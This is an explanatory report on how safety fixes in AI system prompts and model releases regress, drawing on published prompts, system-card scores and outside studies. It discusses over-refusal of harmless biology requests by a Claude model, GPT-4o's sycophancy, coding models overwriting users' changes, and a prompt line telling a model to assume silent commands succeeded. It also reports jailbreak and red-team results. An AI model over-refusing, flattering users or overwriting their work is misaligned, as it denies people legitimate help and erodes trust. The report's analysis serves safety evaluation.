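Rewriting a system prompt can narrow a rule. With Claude 4, Anthropic added malicious code to the list of things Claude should refuse. The rule in Sonnet 4.5's prompt covered requests that looked innocent, such as asking the model to explain or speed up code that seemed malicious. It also listed "election material" among the things the model must not write. The Opus 4.5 prompt has a shorter rule that still forbids working on malicious code but contains neither detail. The shorter rule may work just as well, and Anthropic has separate policies on elections. A tester would want to check whether the model still refuses to speed up suspicious code, because the prompt no longer mentions that case.

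Claude Code originally used almost the same wording. Zechner found that by August 2025 Anthropic had replaced it there with an instruction to help only with defensive security tasks. The Claude apps' prompt still had the old wording that October, so Anthropic would have had to copy any improvement from one version to the other by hand.

Anthropic also deleted an instruction that Claude Code should explain any non-trivial command before running it, especially one that would change the user's system. Zechner suspected that Anthropic did this partly to reduce the load on its servers. Another deleted line told the model to clean up files it created for testing. Zechner supposed that Anthropic removed it because the model was deleting things it shouldn't. If so, the deletion was the fix, and restoring an old prompt would undo it.

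New rules can also work against old ones. Opus 4.7's prompt expanded the child safety section and instructed the model to treat later requests with extreme caution after refusing one on child safety grounds. If a user showed signs of disordered eating, the model was to give no precise diet or exercise numbers for the rest of the conversation. But the same prompt also instructed the model to keep disclaimers brief and, when a request left out minor details, to make a reasonable attempt instead of interviewing the user first.

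If the parent asking about paracetamol used the Claude app instead of the pharmacy's assistant, the model might treat the child's weight as a minor detail. But the app's prompt allows questions when the model can't answer without the missing information, so a careful model would still ask for the weight.

### Two studies of many prompts

*AISPA* measures how much of this text is meant to protect users. Lin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out passages that protected users or worked against them. Six trained annotators checked its proposals, then three experts decided the final labels, calling a passage problematic only if all three agreed. The remaining 1,818 passages produced 2,346 protective entries and 74 problematic ones, because some passages counted under more than one of eight headings, such as privacy or truthfulness.

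Between 2024 and 2025, the average number of protective entries per product rose from 15.0 to 38.4, but the prompts grew faster, from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000. Based on these averages, protective entries fell from roughly 1.7 per thousand characters to at most 1.3. The products differ from period to period, so the rise in entries doesn't show that any one company kept its earlier fixes.

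Thirty-four of the 88 products (38.6%) had at least one problematic entry, usually alongside protective ones. One prompt included an instruction to assume that any command with no visible output had worked and to carry on. Problematic entries in Grok's prompts fell from six in Grok 2 to none in Grok 4, then rose to two in Grok 4.2. The counts don't show whether old instructions had returned or xAI had written new ones.

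A rising number of protective entries in a system prompt can hide the loss of an individual fix. Claude's main chatbot prompt went from 26 such entries with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 81 with Opus 4.6, but the line against praising questions was added and later removed within that period.

For *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, about 370 of them distinct, and used a simple program to sort the paragraphs by vocabulary. Instructions about tools and procedures made up 58% of the words, and safety policy about 5%. The program agreed with a reference label on only 35 of 48 sample paragraphs, so these shares are rough, but the gap is large. Most people who edit such a prompt are probably working on a tool or a format rather than the safety lines.

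Many files also contain instructions that could conflict. Patsakis and colleagues found language about both brevity and thoroughness in 286 of them, and instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them in 85. Some of these instructions may apply to different situations, so these are counts of possible conflicts.

Their most useful comparison pairs five of Anthropic's published prompts with leaked copies for the same models.

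| Average of five pairs | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
| Share on tools and procedures | 17.1% | 57.2% |
| Share on safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |

In four of the pairs, the leaked copy contained between 76% and 94% of the published text word for word, which suggests that those leaks are largely genuine. Sonnet 4.6 was the exception at 38%. The published prompts contain about 15% as much text as the leaked copies. Safety text makes up a smaller share of the leaked copies, but on these averages it comes to about 1,800 words, compared with 1,060 in the published prompts. Some safety fixes may be in the text that Anthropic doesn't publish.

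Leaked copies are a much less reliable record of how prompts changed. In one collection, an average of 15,049 words changed between consecutive Claude prompts, compared with 1,319 for Anthropic's official Sonnet prompts. Patsakis and colleagues treat the difference as instability in the leaked record, since collectors capture different parts of a prompt on different days. If a safety line appears in one leaked copy but not the next, the second collector may have missed it.

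### A fix in one product and the users of another

Anthropic's updates to its app prompts do not apply to the API, and neither do some of its election safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company trains the model to be politically neutral and then reinforces this through the system prompt on Claude.ai. When users there ask about voter registration or polling places, a banner directs them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. A company that builds its own voting assistant on the API gets the trained behaviour but has to supply the prompt instructions and the banner itself.

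This difference led to a dispute after a test before the US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned researchers to ask seven AI products common voter questions, worded exactly as in popular Google searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated, compared with one in three of Claude's answers. Some errors could have made a person miss a deadline.

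NPR put the findings to the companies in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises the NPR story, Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used the API. The testers said they had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

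If the testers are right, the missing app prompt doesn't explain the errors. But they described that comparison as internal, and the coverage gave no figures for it. The two sides may also be talking about different things, because a banner beside an answer can help a voter even when the answer is equally wrong. A clearer test would ask the same model the same questions with and without the app prompt, as Anthropic has done for some of its safety scores.

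Anthropic's own checks that April would not have settled it either, because they measured how often the models searched the web, not whether their answers were correct. Opus 4.7 searched for 92% of questions about the midterms and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%.

Meta raised the same objection in 2024, when it called an election test "meaningless" because the test had used APIs. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* counters that many apps and websites run on those APIs, so voters may use them without knowing it.

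In NPR's own test, Claude at first declined to recommend candidates but produced lists of them after two or three prompts. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had recently updated the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its answers to such requests. Products that other companies build on the API would not receive that update.

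## Safety scores from one release to the next

Test scores can show how a model's behaviour changed, in addition to the changes in instructions that prompt archives show. OpenAI and Anthropic publish these scores in system cards, which report a model's tests and risks when it is released. When a company runs the same test on several versions, readers can sometimes see that a failure was fixed in one release and partly returned in the next. Readers can seldom tell the cause from the scores, because a company can change the training data, reward signals and filters in the same release.

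### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI used to report results on a standard set of requests for content that its policies forbid. By August 2025 its models handled nearly all of them correctly, so the set no longer showed small changes, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company moved to a harder set called Production Benchmarks, with long conversations that resemble difficult examples from real use.

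OpenAI built these conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly. Many include bad replies from an earlier model, so the new model has to change course mid-conversation. A language model then grades the new model's reply against OpenAI's policy. The score is the share of replies that pass, so a score of 0.90 means one in ten replies to these hard cases was unsafe, a far higher rate than in ordinary use.

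These tests come closer than any others published to being regression tests for safety fixes, but OpenAI publishes only an average for each category. If a score falls from 0.944 to 0.883, the old version failed 56 of every 1,000 cases and the new one fails 117. Between 61 and 117 of the new version's failures are negative flips, meaning cases the old version passed, depending on how many of the old failures the new version repaired. Readers can't tell from the average where in that range the number falls or which cases broke.

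### A mental-health repair and the release after it

After working with more than 170 mental-health experts, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also added two test sets, one for users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania and one for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Neither set existed when the August version launched, so OpenAI tested that version on them retrospectively.

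GPT-5.1 Instant followed in November. OpenAI presented it as more conversational and better at following instructions. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which compares three versions of the fast chat model.

| Production Benchmark | August 2025 | October 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
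| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| Sexual content | 0.782 | 0.951 | 0.917 |
| Violence | 0.829 | 0.953 | 0.938 |
| Harassment | 0.683 | 0.745 | 0.836 |
| Hate | 0.740 | 0.806 | 0.897 |

GPT-5.1 Instant kept most of the October repair, including about 91% of the gain in mental health and 86% of the gain in emotional reliance. Even so, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on the mental-health cases and from 1.4% to 5.5% on the emotional-reliance cases. The model improved on harassment and hate, and its score on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, rose from 0.850 to 0.976. An overall safety average could therefore have risen even though the October repair had weakened.

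This case at least partly meets three of the four conditions for silent reintroduction. OpenAI knew of the failure, a fix had greatly reduced it, and a release with other aims weakened the fix. But the loss was not silent, because OpenAI's own tests, which were only weeks old, detected it and the company published the result. If OpenAI had fixed the behaviour without writing tests for it, GPT-5.1 would have looked like an improvement in most of the remaining categories.

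The slower reasoning model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, changed differently. Its mental-health score rose from 0.466 to 0.684, while its emotional-reliance score fell from 0.812 to 0.785. It also scored lower on harassment, hate and sexual content, and on self-harm requests that included an image. Models in the same release can therefore improve and worsen in different safety categories.

### What live traffic can add

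OpenAI also measured the new models in A/B tests with real users. Compared with the October version, GPT-5.1 Instant appeared slightly better on mental health, unchanged on self-harm and worse on emotional reliance, though on emotional reliance it was still better than the August version. All three comparisons with the October version had low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking improved on emotional reliance, with high statistical confidence, although its score on the hard cases had fallen.

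Tests on hard cases and on live traffic measure different things, so both results can be right. A model might become safer in the many mild conversations and less safe in the few extreme ones. OpenAI reported the direction and confidence of the live results but gave no figures. It said the error bars were wide because bad responses were extremely rare and the A/B tests were small.

In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that unsafe replies about mental health would fall from about 0.03% of responses to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A company would need to test roughly 390,000 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

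OpenAI made that estimate before release by taking conversations users had with GPT-5.5, having GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labeling the results with an automatic grader. The same test predicted that unsafe sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that these were the only two statistically significant changes, at a lenient 10% threshold and without correcting for testing several categories.

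Replaying real conversations means that OpenAI does not rely only on cases it chose because they were hard. But the new model writes only the last reply, so the method cannot show how a conversation would have developed if that model had written the earlier replies too. It also leaves out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and conversations that include images or other media.

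### When the yardstick changes

The August and October versions have different scores on OpenAI's October and November cards.

| Production Benchmark | August version, October card | August version, November card | October version, October card | October version, November card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.251 | 0.926 | 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.688 | 0.976 | 0.986 |
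| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.933 | 0.893 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.858 | 0.890 | 0.943 |

The August score for emotional reliance changed by 0.181 between the October and November cards, over four times the 0.041 that GPT-5.1 Instant lost. For self-harm intent, the update reduced unsafe replies by almost half on the October card but made no difference on the November card. OpenAI had warned that the two new evaluations might change, but the self-harm tests were not among them.

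Comparisons within one card are more reliable than comparisons across cards, because OpenAI can run all the versions on the same cases with the same grader. Taking the October model's mental-health score from its own card and GPT-5.1's from the next would give a loss of 0.043 instead of 0.061. The error would be much larger for jailbreaks. On the October card, the August model scored between 0.926 and 0.967 in the four categories of a jailbreak test called StrongReject, but in November it scored 0.683 overall on an adapted version.

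Renamed tests also make scores harder to compare. By July 2026 OpenAI had merged its hate and harassment tests and renamed its violence test "gore", which it said was still the same underlying evaluation. Yet GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.930 on violence in November 2025 and 0.800 on gore in July 2026. OpenAI says that its graders and datasets change over time and that it usually tests the latest versions of older models, so a change in the grader, the dataset or the model could explain the gap.

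If OpenAI repairs a model after launch, later system cards compare the next model with the repaired version. That is the right comparison for users about to be moved to the new model, but the table omits the earlier failure, which makes the fix harder to trace.

Mistakes in running a test can also change scores. Nineteen days after publishing the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health test because the test was misconfigured. If a team had compared the original scores with an older model's, part of the difference would have come from the test setup.

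### Were the losses recovered?

OpenAI probably reversed the drop in safety scores seen in GPT-5.1 Instant, but changes in its tests make this hard to confirm. dig.watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier versions on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The report gave no figures, and GPT-5.2 could have improved on GPT-5.1 without returning to the October level.

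By August 2026 OpenAI was testing models in conversations with a simulated user that responds to what the model writes. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for an update to the ChatGPT models, compares several releases on this test.

| Simulated conversations | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 |
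| Emotional reliance | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Self-harm | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

These scores look better than GPT-5.1 Instant's 0.883 and 0.945, but they aren't directly comparable. The older test scored only the final reply in each conversation, while the new one measures the share of all the model's messages that pass. If a model writes ten replies and only the last is unsafe, the conversation scores zero on the old measure and 0.9 on the new one. The August card's figures can't be used to convert between the two measures because its older-style benchmarks no longer include mental health and emotional reliance.

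The self-harm row shows another fix that a later release partly undid. The June update raised the score from 0.852 to 0.967, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost more than half of that gain, as the share of unsafe messages tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant but saw no increase in bad responses in its live experiments. It released the model and promised to monitor it and investigate the discrepancy between the two results. On the older-style self-harm benchmark, the two versions scored almost the same, 0.937 and 0.934, so a company running only that test would have missed the drop.

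The gore score fell from 0.812 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.604 for GPT-5.5 Instant. It rose to 0.797 with the May update and 0.827 with the June update, then fell to 0.765 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who compared only GPT-5.3 Instant with the June update would have seen a small improvement and missed the drop between them.

For the next major model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations. This is encouraging, but if the comparison used the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the baseline for self-harm is weak, because a model could match its score of 0.901 and still be well below the June update. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included a test called MentalHealthBench alongside the simulated conversations. Each new test may be better than the last, but changing tests makes it harder to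 track a fix from 2025 across releases.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, brought a different regression. According to the system card highlights listed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well and adjusted how readily they refuse high-risk requests. The models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers intend. None of the highlights concerns mental health, so they do not establish whether the mental-health gains of October 2025 survived.

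SecureBio, an outside group, found one of GPT-6.2's safety losses before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an early variant with the biological filters switched off. In one misuse test, earlier pre-release models had still refused the requests under those conditions, but this variant rarely did. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production filters had refused throughout, so testing only those would not have revealed that the model itself had become less likely to refuse.

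### The goblins and a fix that came too late

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins shows how a company can find and fix the cause of a behaviour and still release another model that has it. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. The numbers were still small enough that nobody was alarmed, and the habit had not shown up in test scores or training metrics.

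The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced it to the "Nerdy" personality. That personality's system prompt called for playful language, which explained part of the problem. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

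That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. According to OpenAI, training rewarded some playful answers that happened to contain goblins, the model produced more such answers, and OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as examples for later training. The habit could then continue without the Nerdy personality or the reward.

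Besides retiring the personality and removing the reward, OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data, but these changes came too late for GPT-5.5 and could only help later models. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The prompt line in Codex could suppress the habit there.

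The same timing could affect a dangerous behaviour. A company that trains several models at once may repair one in March and release another in April whose training began in February. The April model could lack the repair, though people would probably assume from its newer version number that it had it. OpenAI's goblin behaviour was also unusually easy to track, because a program can count the word "goblin". It would be much harder to search millions of conversations for cases where a model failed to ask about a child's last dose of paracetamol.

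### The same model with and without a system prompt

Scores can also differ between products that use the same model. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) tests models both through the API, with no added instructions, and on claude.ai, with the standard system prompt. One test gives the model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, each pair asking for the same thing from opposing perspectives. In another, a simulated user tries over several messages to get the model to break Anthropic's election rules.

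| Test and models | API, old → new | claude.ai, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Political even-handedness, Sonnet 5 → 5.5 | 86.2% → 97.9% | 95.7% → 99.0% |
| Acknowledging other political views, Sonnet 5 → 5.5 | 45.7% → 41.4% | 52.9% → 60.2% |
| Appropriate conduct in election conversations, Haiku 4.5 → 5.5 | 93% → 99% | 87% → 98% |

After the upgrade from Sonnet 5 to 5.5, the model acknowledged other views more often on claude.ai but slightly less often through the API. Anthropic notes that the claude.ai prompt tells Claude to engage even-handedly across viewpoints. That prompt may also have changed between the two models, so the new weights may not account for the whole difference. Either way, a company that builds on the API could see this behaviour get worse even though it improved on claude.ai.

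The gap in even-handedness between the two settings shrank from 9.5 points to 1.1, which suggests that Anthropic trained Sonnet 5.5 to do much of what had previously depended on the prompt. Haiku 4.5 behaved worse on claude.ai than through the API in the election conversations, so a system prompt does not always make a model safer. On a test about disordered eating, Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower for safety than Opus 5 when both were used through the API (95.64% against 96.89%). On claude.ai the difference was within the margin of error.

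OpenAI's system cards describe two attempts to move a fix from the prompt into the weights. In one, after the flattering version of GPT-4o, the company used a measure of sycophancy as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. The fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 on OpenAI's sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. OpenAI said that system prompts are easy to modify but affect outputs less than further training does.

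The other attempt was less successful. OpenAI's coding models sometimes overwrite a user's changes, so the prompts for earlier models included instructions to be careful. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained the model to be careful and dropped those instructions so that it could work more independently. The score for avoiding overwrites fell from 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.73 for Luna, the smallest model. When the test also required a correct result, Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44. The drop for Sol is small and the weights changed too, but it shows why a team should measure a behaviour before and after deleting the instructions that protected it.

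### Comparisons by outside researchers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early comparison of this kind, became famous for reporting that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was far worse than the March version at judging whether a number was prime. The test could not fully support that claim. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in it was prime, so a model that switched from nearly always answering yes to nearly always answering no would seem to have lost an ability it might never have had.

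The distinction between behaviour and ability still matters, though both versions of GPT-4 are long out of date. If a model can still recognise a dangerous request but no longer refuses it, users face the same danger as if it had lost the ability. But the repair may be easier, because adding a line to the prompt could restore the old behaviour.

Regressions can also make a model too cautious. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models, including three successive versions of Claude Opus, on 141 biology prompts. The prompts form 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group ask for the same kind of protein-design work on different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein with borderline risk, and a protein that could be misused. Every model received the same short system prompt and responded to each biology prompt five times.

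The researchers measured how well each model told risky prompts from harmless ones using Youden's J, which is the share of risky prompts the model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. For example, a hypothetical model that refuses 60% of the risky prompts and 10% of the harmless ones has a J of 0.50. If it starts refusing 42.5% of the harmless ones and catches no more of the risky ones, J falls by 65% to 0.175. The J of Opus 4.7 was 65% lower than that of the earlier versions, and its detection of risky prompts had not improved. Scientists who had relied on Opus 4.5 or 4.6 for legitimate work could therefore lose a working tool with no added protection against misuse.

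When safety scores change between releases, the new weights may not be the cause. Of the refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8% had the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues think a small set of standard refusals attached to the API explains this better than case-by-case reasoning by the model. A customer who changes only the model name may therefore also get a different filter.

The broadest outside comparison covers eight releases but is harder to trust. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave 726 prompts to two generations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba. Professional red teamers had written the prompts, half of them text and half text with images. From 82,256 human ratings of harm, they concluded that attacks were more successful against the newer GPT and Claude models than against the older ones, but less successful against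 the newer models from Mistral and Alibaba.

The study's figures for the size of these changes conflict. GPT-4o produced harmful content for 4.3% of the text prompts and GPT-5 for 26.2%, yet the summary reports a 4% decrease on text. Claude's individual results rise from below 3% to 19–20%, but the summary reports a 10% increase. The number of raters also fell from 17 to 12 between rounds, so stricter judgements could explain part of the change. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often, which makes some increase plausible, but the study cannot establish how much safety they lost.

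*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a separate outside test of three Claude models. The test found that a point release lost the robustness gained in the previous release, although the setup differed between rounds.

### Predicting which cases will break

Besides the old model's uncertainty, Sheng and Lu tested several signs that developers could use to decide which cases to check first. Some came from a single version, such as the new model's confidence in its answer. Others were measures of how much the update had changed the model, such as the change in the probability of a particular answer or in the model's internal representation of the text.

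Sheng and Lu first used the new model's confidence to rank answers by how likely they were to be flips. They then added one other sign at a time and checked whether the ranking improved on held-out cases. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while changes in probability helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No sign was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best one alone.

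The results on code are based on few failures, with only 10 to 17 flips per update in one of the two programming tests. Even so, the method worked well enough to suggest that a system could partly protect against regressions by sending the riskiest questions back to the old model. The drawback for a safety fix is that the old model may have failures that the new one repaired.

Checking for most of the warning signs also requires access to a model's internal workings, which commercial APIs do not expose. If the pharmacy in the earlier example used a closed model through one of these APIs, it would instead have to ask the new version its stored dosing questions and read the answers.

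## Experiments that change only the system prompt

Release scores rarely show which change mattered, but researchers can isolate the system prompt's effect by changing only that prompt and testing the same model on the same user requests. Anthropic did this with the Claude Code length limit, but only while investigating complaints, and it reported the effect on coding quality, not safety. Some academic experiments measure refusals directly, though most use much shorter and simpler prompts than real products do.

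### Two reasons a model may refuse less

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on the same requests under each of 72 system prompts. Each prompt set one of eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing dangerous requests or asking about unclear ones, at one of three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit prompts explained when it applied, and the most detailed ones added what to do in doubtful cases. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote three wordings for each combination of priority and clarity.

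If a model refuses fewer dangerous requests after a prompt edit, it may have become worse at telling them from harmless ones, or it may tell them apart as well as before but refuse less readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, can separate these two explanations.

The theory assumes that each request appears more or less dangerous to the model. Harmless requests cluster at the low end of this scale and unsafe ones at the high end, but the clusters overlap. The model refuses everything above some threshold. The distance between the clusters is d' (pronounced "d-prime"), and the position of the threshold is c. Researchers can't observe either directly, so they calculate both from H, the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and FA, the share of safe requests that it refuses:

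d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A higher d' means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better. A higher c means it refuses fewer requests, both safe and unsafe.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones:

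d' = 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56

c = −½[1.28 + (−1.28)] = 0

Users complain that the model is preachy, so a developer softens the system prompt. The edit moves c to 0.5 and leaves d' alone. Rearranging the formulas gives the new refusal rates:

z(H) = d'/2 − c = 0.78, so H is about 78%

z(FA) = −d'/2 − c = −1.78, so FA is about 4%

False refusals fall from 10% to 4%, as the developer wanted, but the share of unsafe requests that the model fails to refuse rises from 10% to 22%.

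The developer could easily mistake this for a pure improvement, because unsafe requests are rare in most products. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are unsafe, the model with the old prompt refuses 990 safe requests and answers 10 unsafe ones. With the new prompt, it refuses about 370 safe requests and answers 22 unsafe ones. The share of requests it handles correctly rises from 90% to 96%, and users complain less, even though it answers more than twice as many unsafe requests.

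### What changed in the 13 models

The refusal analysis used 850 requests, 600 unsafe and 250 safe. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured each factor's influence with partial eta-squared, a scale from 0 to 1 that compares the variation linked to that factor with the variation that no factor explains.

| Factor | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Which priority the prompt set | 0.080 | 0.286 |
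| How clear the prompt was | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

How well refusals separated safe from unsafe requests (d') depended mostly on the model. The system prompt had a larger and more consistent effect on the threshold for refusing (c), where a lower value means the model refuses more readily. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt prioritized refusing over answering, with an average c of 0.302, compared with 0.553 when it prioritized answering. At a typical d' of 2.4, switching from the prompt that prioritized refusing to the one that prioritized answering would reduce refusals of unsafe requests from about 82% to 74%, and false refusals from about 7% to 4%.

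Average c was 0.363 for the most detailed prompts and 0.506 for the vague ones, while d' hardly differed. At a d' of 2.4, this difference in c would reduce refusals of unsafe requests from about 80% to 76%. An engineer who shortens a paragraph of conditions to "prioritise safety" may therefore make the rule less effective, even though its subject is the same. The average loss is modest, but it could be much larger for the particular failure that the deleted conditions described.

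The evidence is weaker for the most capable models. Because of the cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 of the requests in this analysis. All 13 models had 28 requests in common, only eight of them unsafe. On this small set, the prompt's priority still affected c more than d', but ten of the 13 models were openly downloadable, and most of those were less capable. The study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect in the newest models than for its size.

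The analysis also counts every response other than a refusal as a failure to refuse, even a safe alternative or a question. In the pharmacy example, it would count the right response, asking the parent when the child had the last dose, as a failure. Gupta and Tanwisuth ran a second analysis that distinguished six kinds of response. Prompts that told the model to clarify unclear requests raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%, the largest increase in percentage points for any intended behaviour. A line like the pharmacy's can therefore have a substantial effect, which could shrink if a later edit weakens the line.

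A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, sorted the responses without seeing the requests. A person checked 105 responses from the three frontier models, and Llama's labels matched the person's on 72. The labels matched on 18 of the 21 responses that the person called refusals, but on only five of the 27 that the person called safe alternatives. The refusal figures are therefore more reliable than those for partial help.

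### Rules that compete for attention

The priorities in that experiment appeared one at a time, but real prompts contain many rules. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) added between one and 20 rules to the prompt of a text adventure game. Each required the model to write certain text if the player did a certain thing. The researchers triggered every rule in turn and counted a conversation as a success only if the model followed all of them. Success rates approached zero as the number of rules grew, even though the rules did not conflict and the player was not trying to break them. Prompts that the researchers gathered from two public chatbot collections averaged 5.1 such rules.

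Those models date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones show a similar pattern at higher numbers of rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models for short essays that followed between 10 and 160 rules at once. A program checked each rule. The table shows how often three of the models followed every rule.

| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
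|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |

Some of this decline occurs because a longer list gives the model more chances to fail. If Sonnet 5 had followed 40 rules as reliably as it followed ten, and its errors were independent, it would have written a perfect essay about 77% of the time (0.938⁴). It did so only 24% of the time, so it followed individual rules less reliably when the list was longer.

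Five of the rules, including an exact closing sentence and a fixed number of paragraphs, were in every prompt. Eliav checked these separately and found that models had almost entirely stopped satisfying all five by the time the prompt reached 80 rules. This is the most direct evidence that an instruction can stay in a prompt word for word and lose its effect because developers added others.

The experiment is harsher than most real use, though. All the rules applied to every essay, whereas in the pharmacy's prompt, a rule on refunds wouldn't apply to a question about paracetamol. Fitting dozens of required words into a short text is also difficult in itself. Finally, the rules were about form, and a model that leaves out a closing sentence may still follow a rule against giving dangerous advice.

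Rearranging a prompt without rewording it can also affect compliance. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message improved compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Haiku 4.5, reduced it by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. With 80 rules, Gemini scored 10.7 points lower when Eliav presented them as flowing prose instead of plain lines, and 15 points lower when they were in a table. The same format changes barely affected the other four models. Changing only a prompt's layout may therefore be harmless for most models, but not for all of them.

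Training can make models follow system prompts better. Mu and colleagues gathered 1,850 real prompts and had a model write about 18,500 user messages, roughly half of which conflicted with the rules in the prompt. They used this material, with other data, to train Llama 3.1 8B, first to imitate good replies and then to prefer them to bad ones.

| Test | Before training | After first stage | After both stages |
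|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written cases based on real prompts | 47.3% | 50.6% | 66.9% |
| Long distractions from the prompt's task | 61.9% | 29.2% | 81.0% |
| Users who try to break simple rules | 54.9% | 78.7% | 83.2% |

These scores are out of date, but the middle column is still useful. The first stage made the model much better at resisting users who wanted to break the rules, but its score on distractions fell by more than half. A team that tested only resistance to rule-breaking would have released that version as an improvement.

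Adding a general safety instruction may achieve little in a strong model. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) compared agents with and without extra safety instructions in the system prompt. The instructions raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.4 points and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3, and lowered that of GPT-5.2 Pro by 0.3. The weaker DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 5.5 points. Protections that act outside the prompt while the agent is working helped every model more, by between 2.8 and 7.7 points. Deleting a general safety instruction may therefore make little difference in a strong model. But a developer who adds one after an incident and sees the failure disappear should check whether the instruction was the reason.

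### Edits that improve one task and damage another

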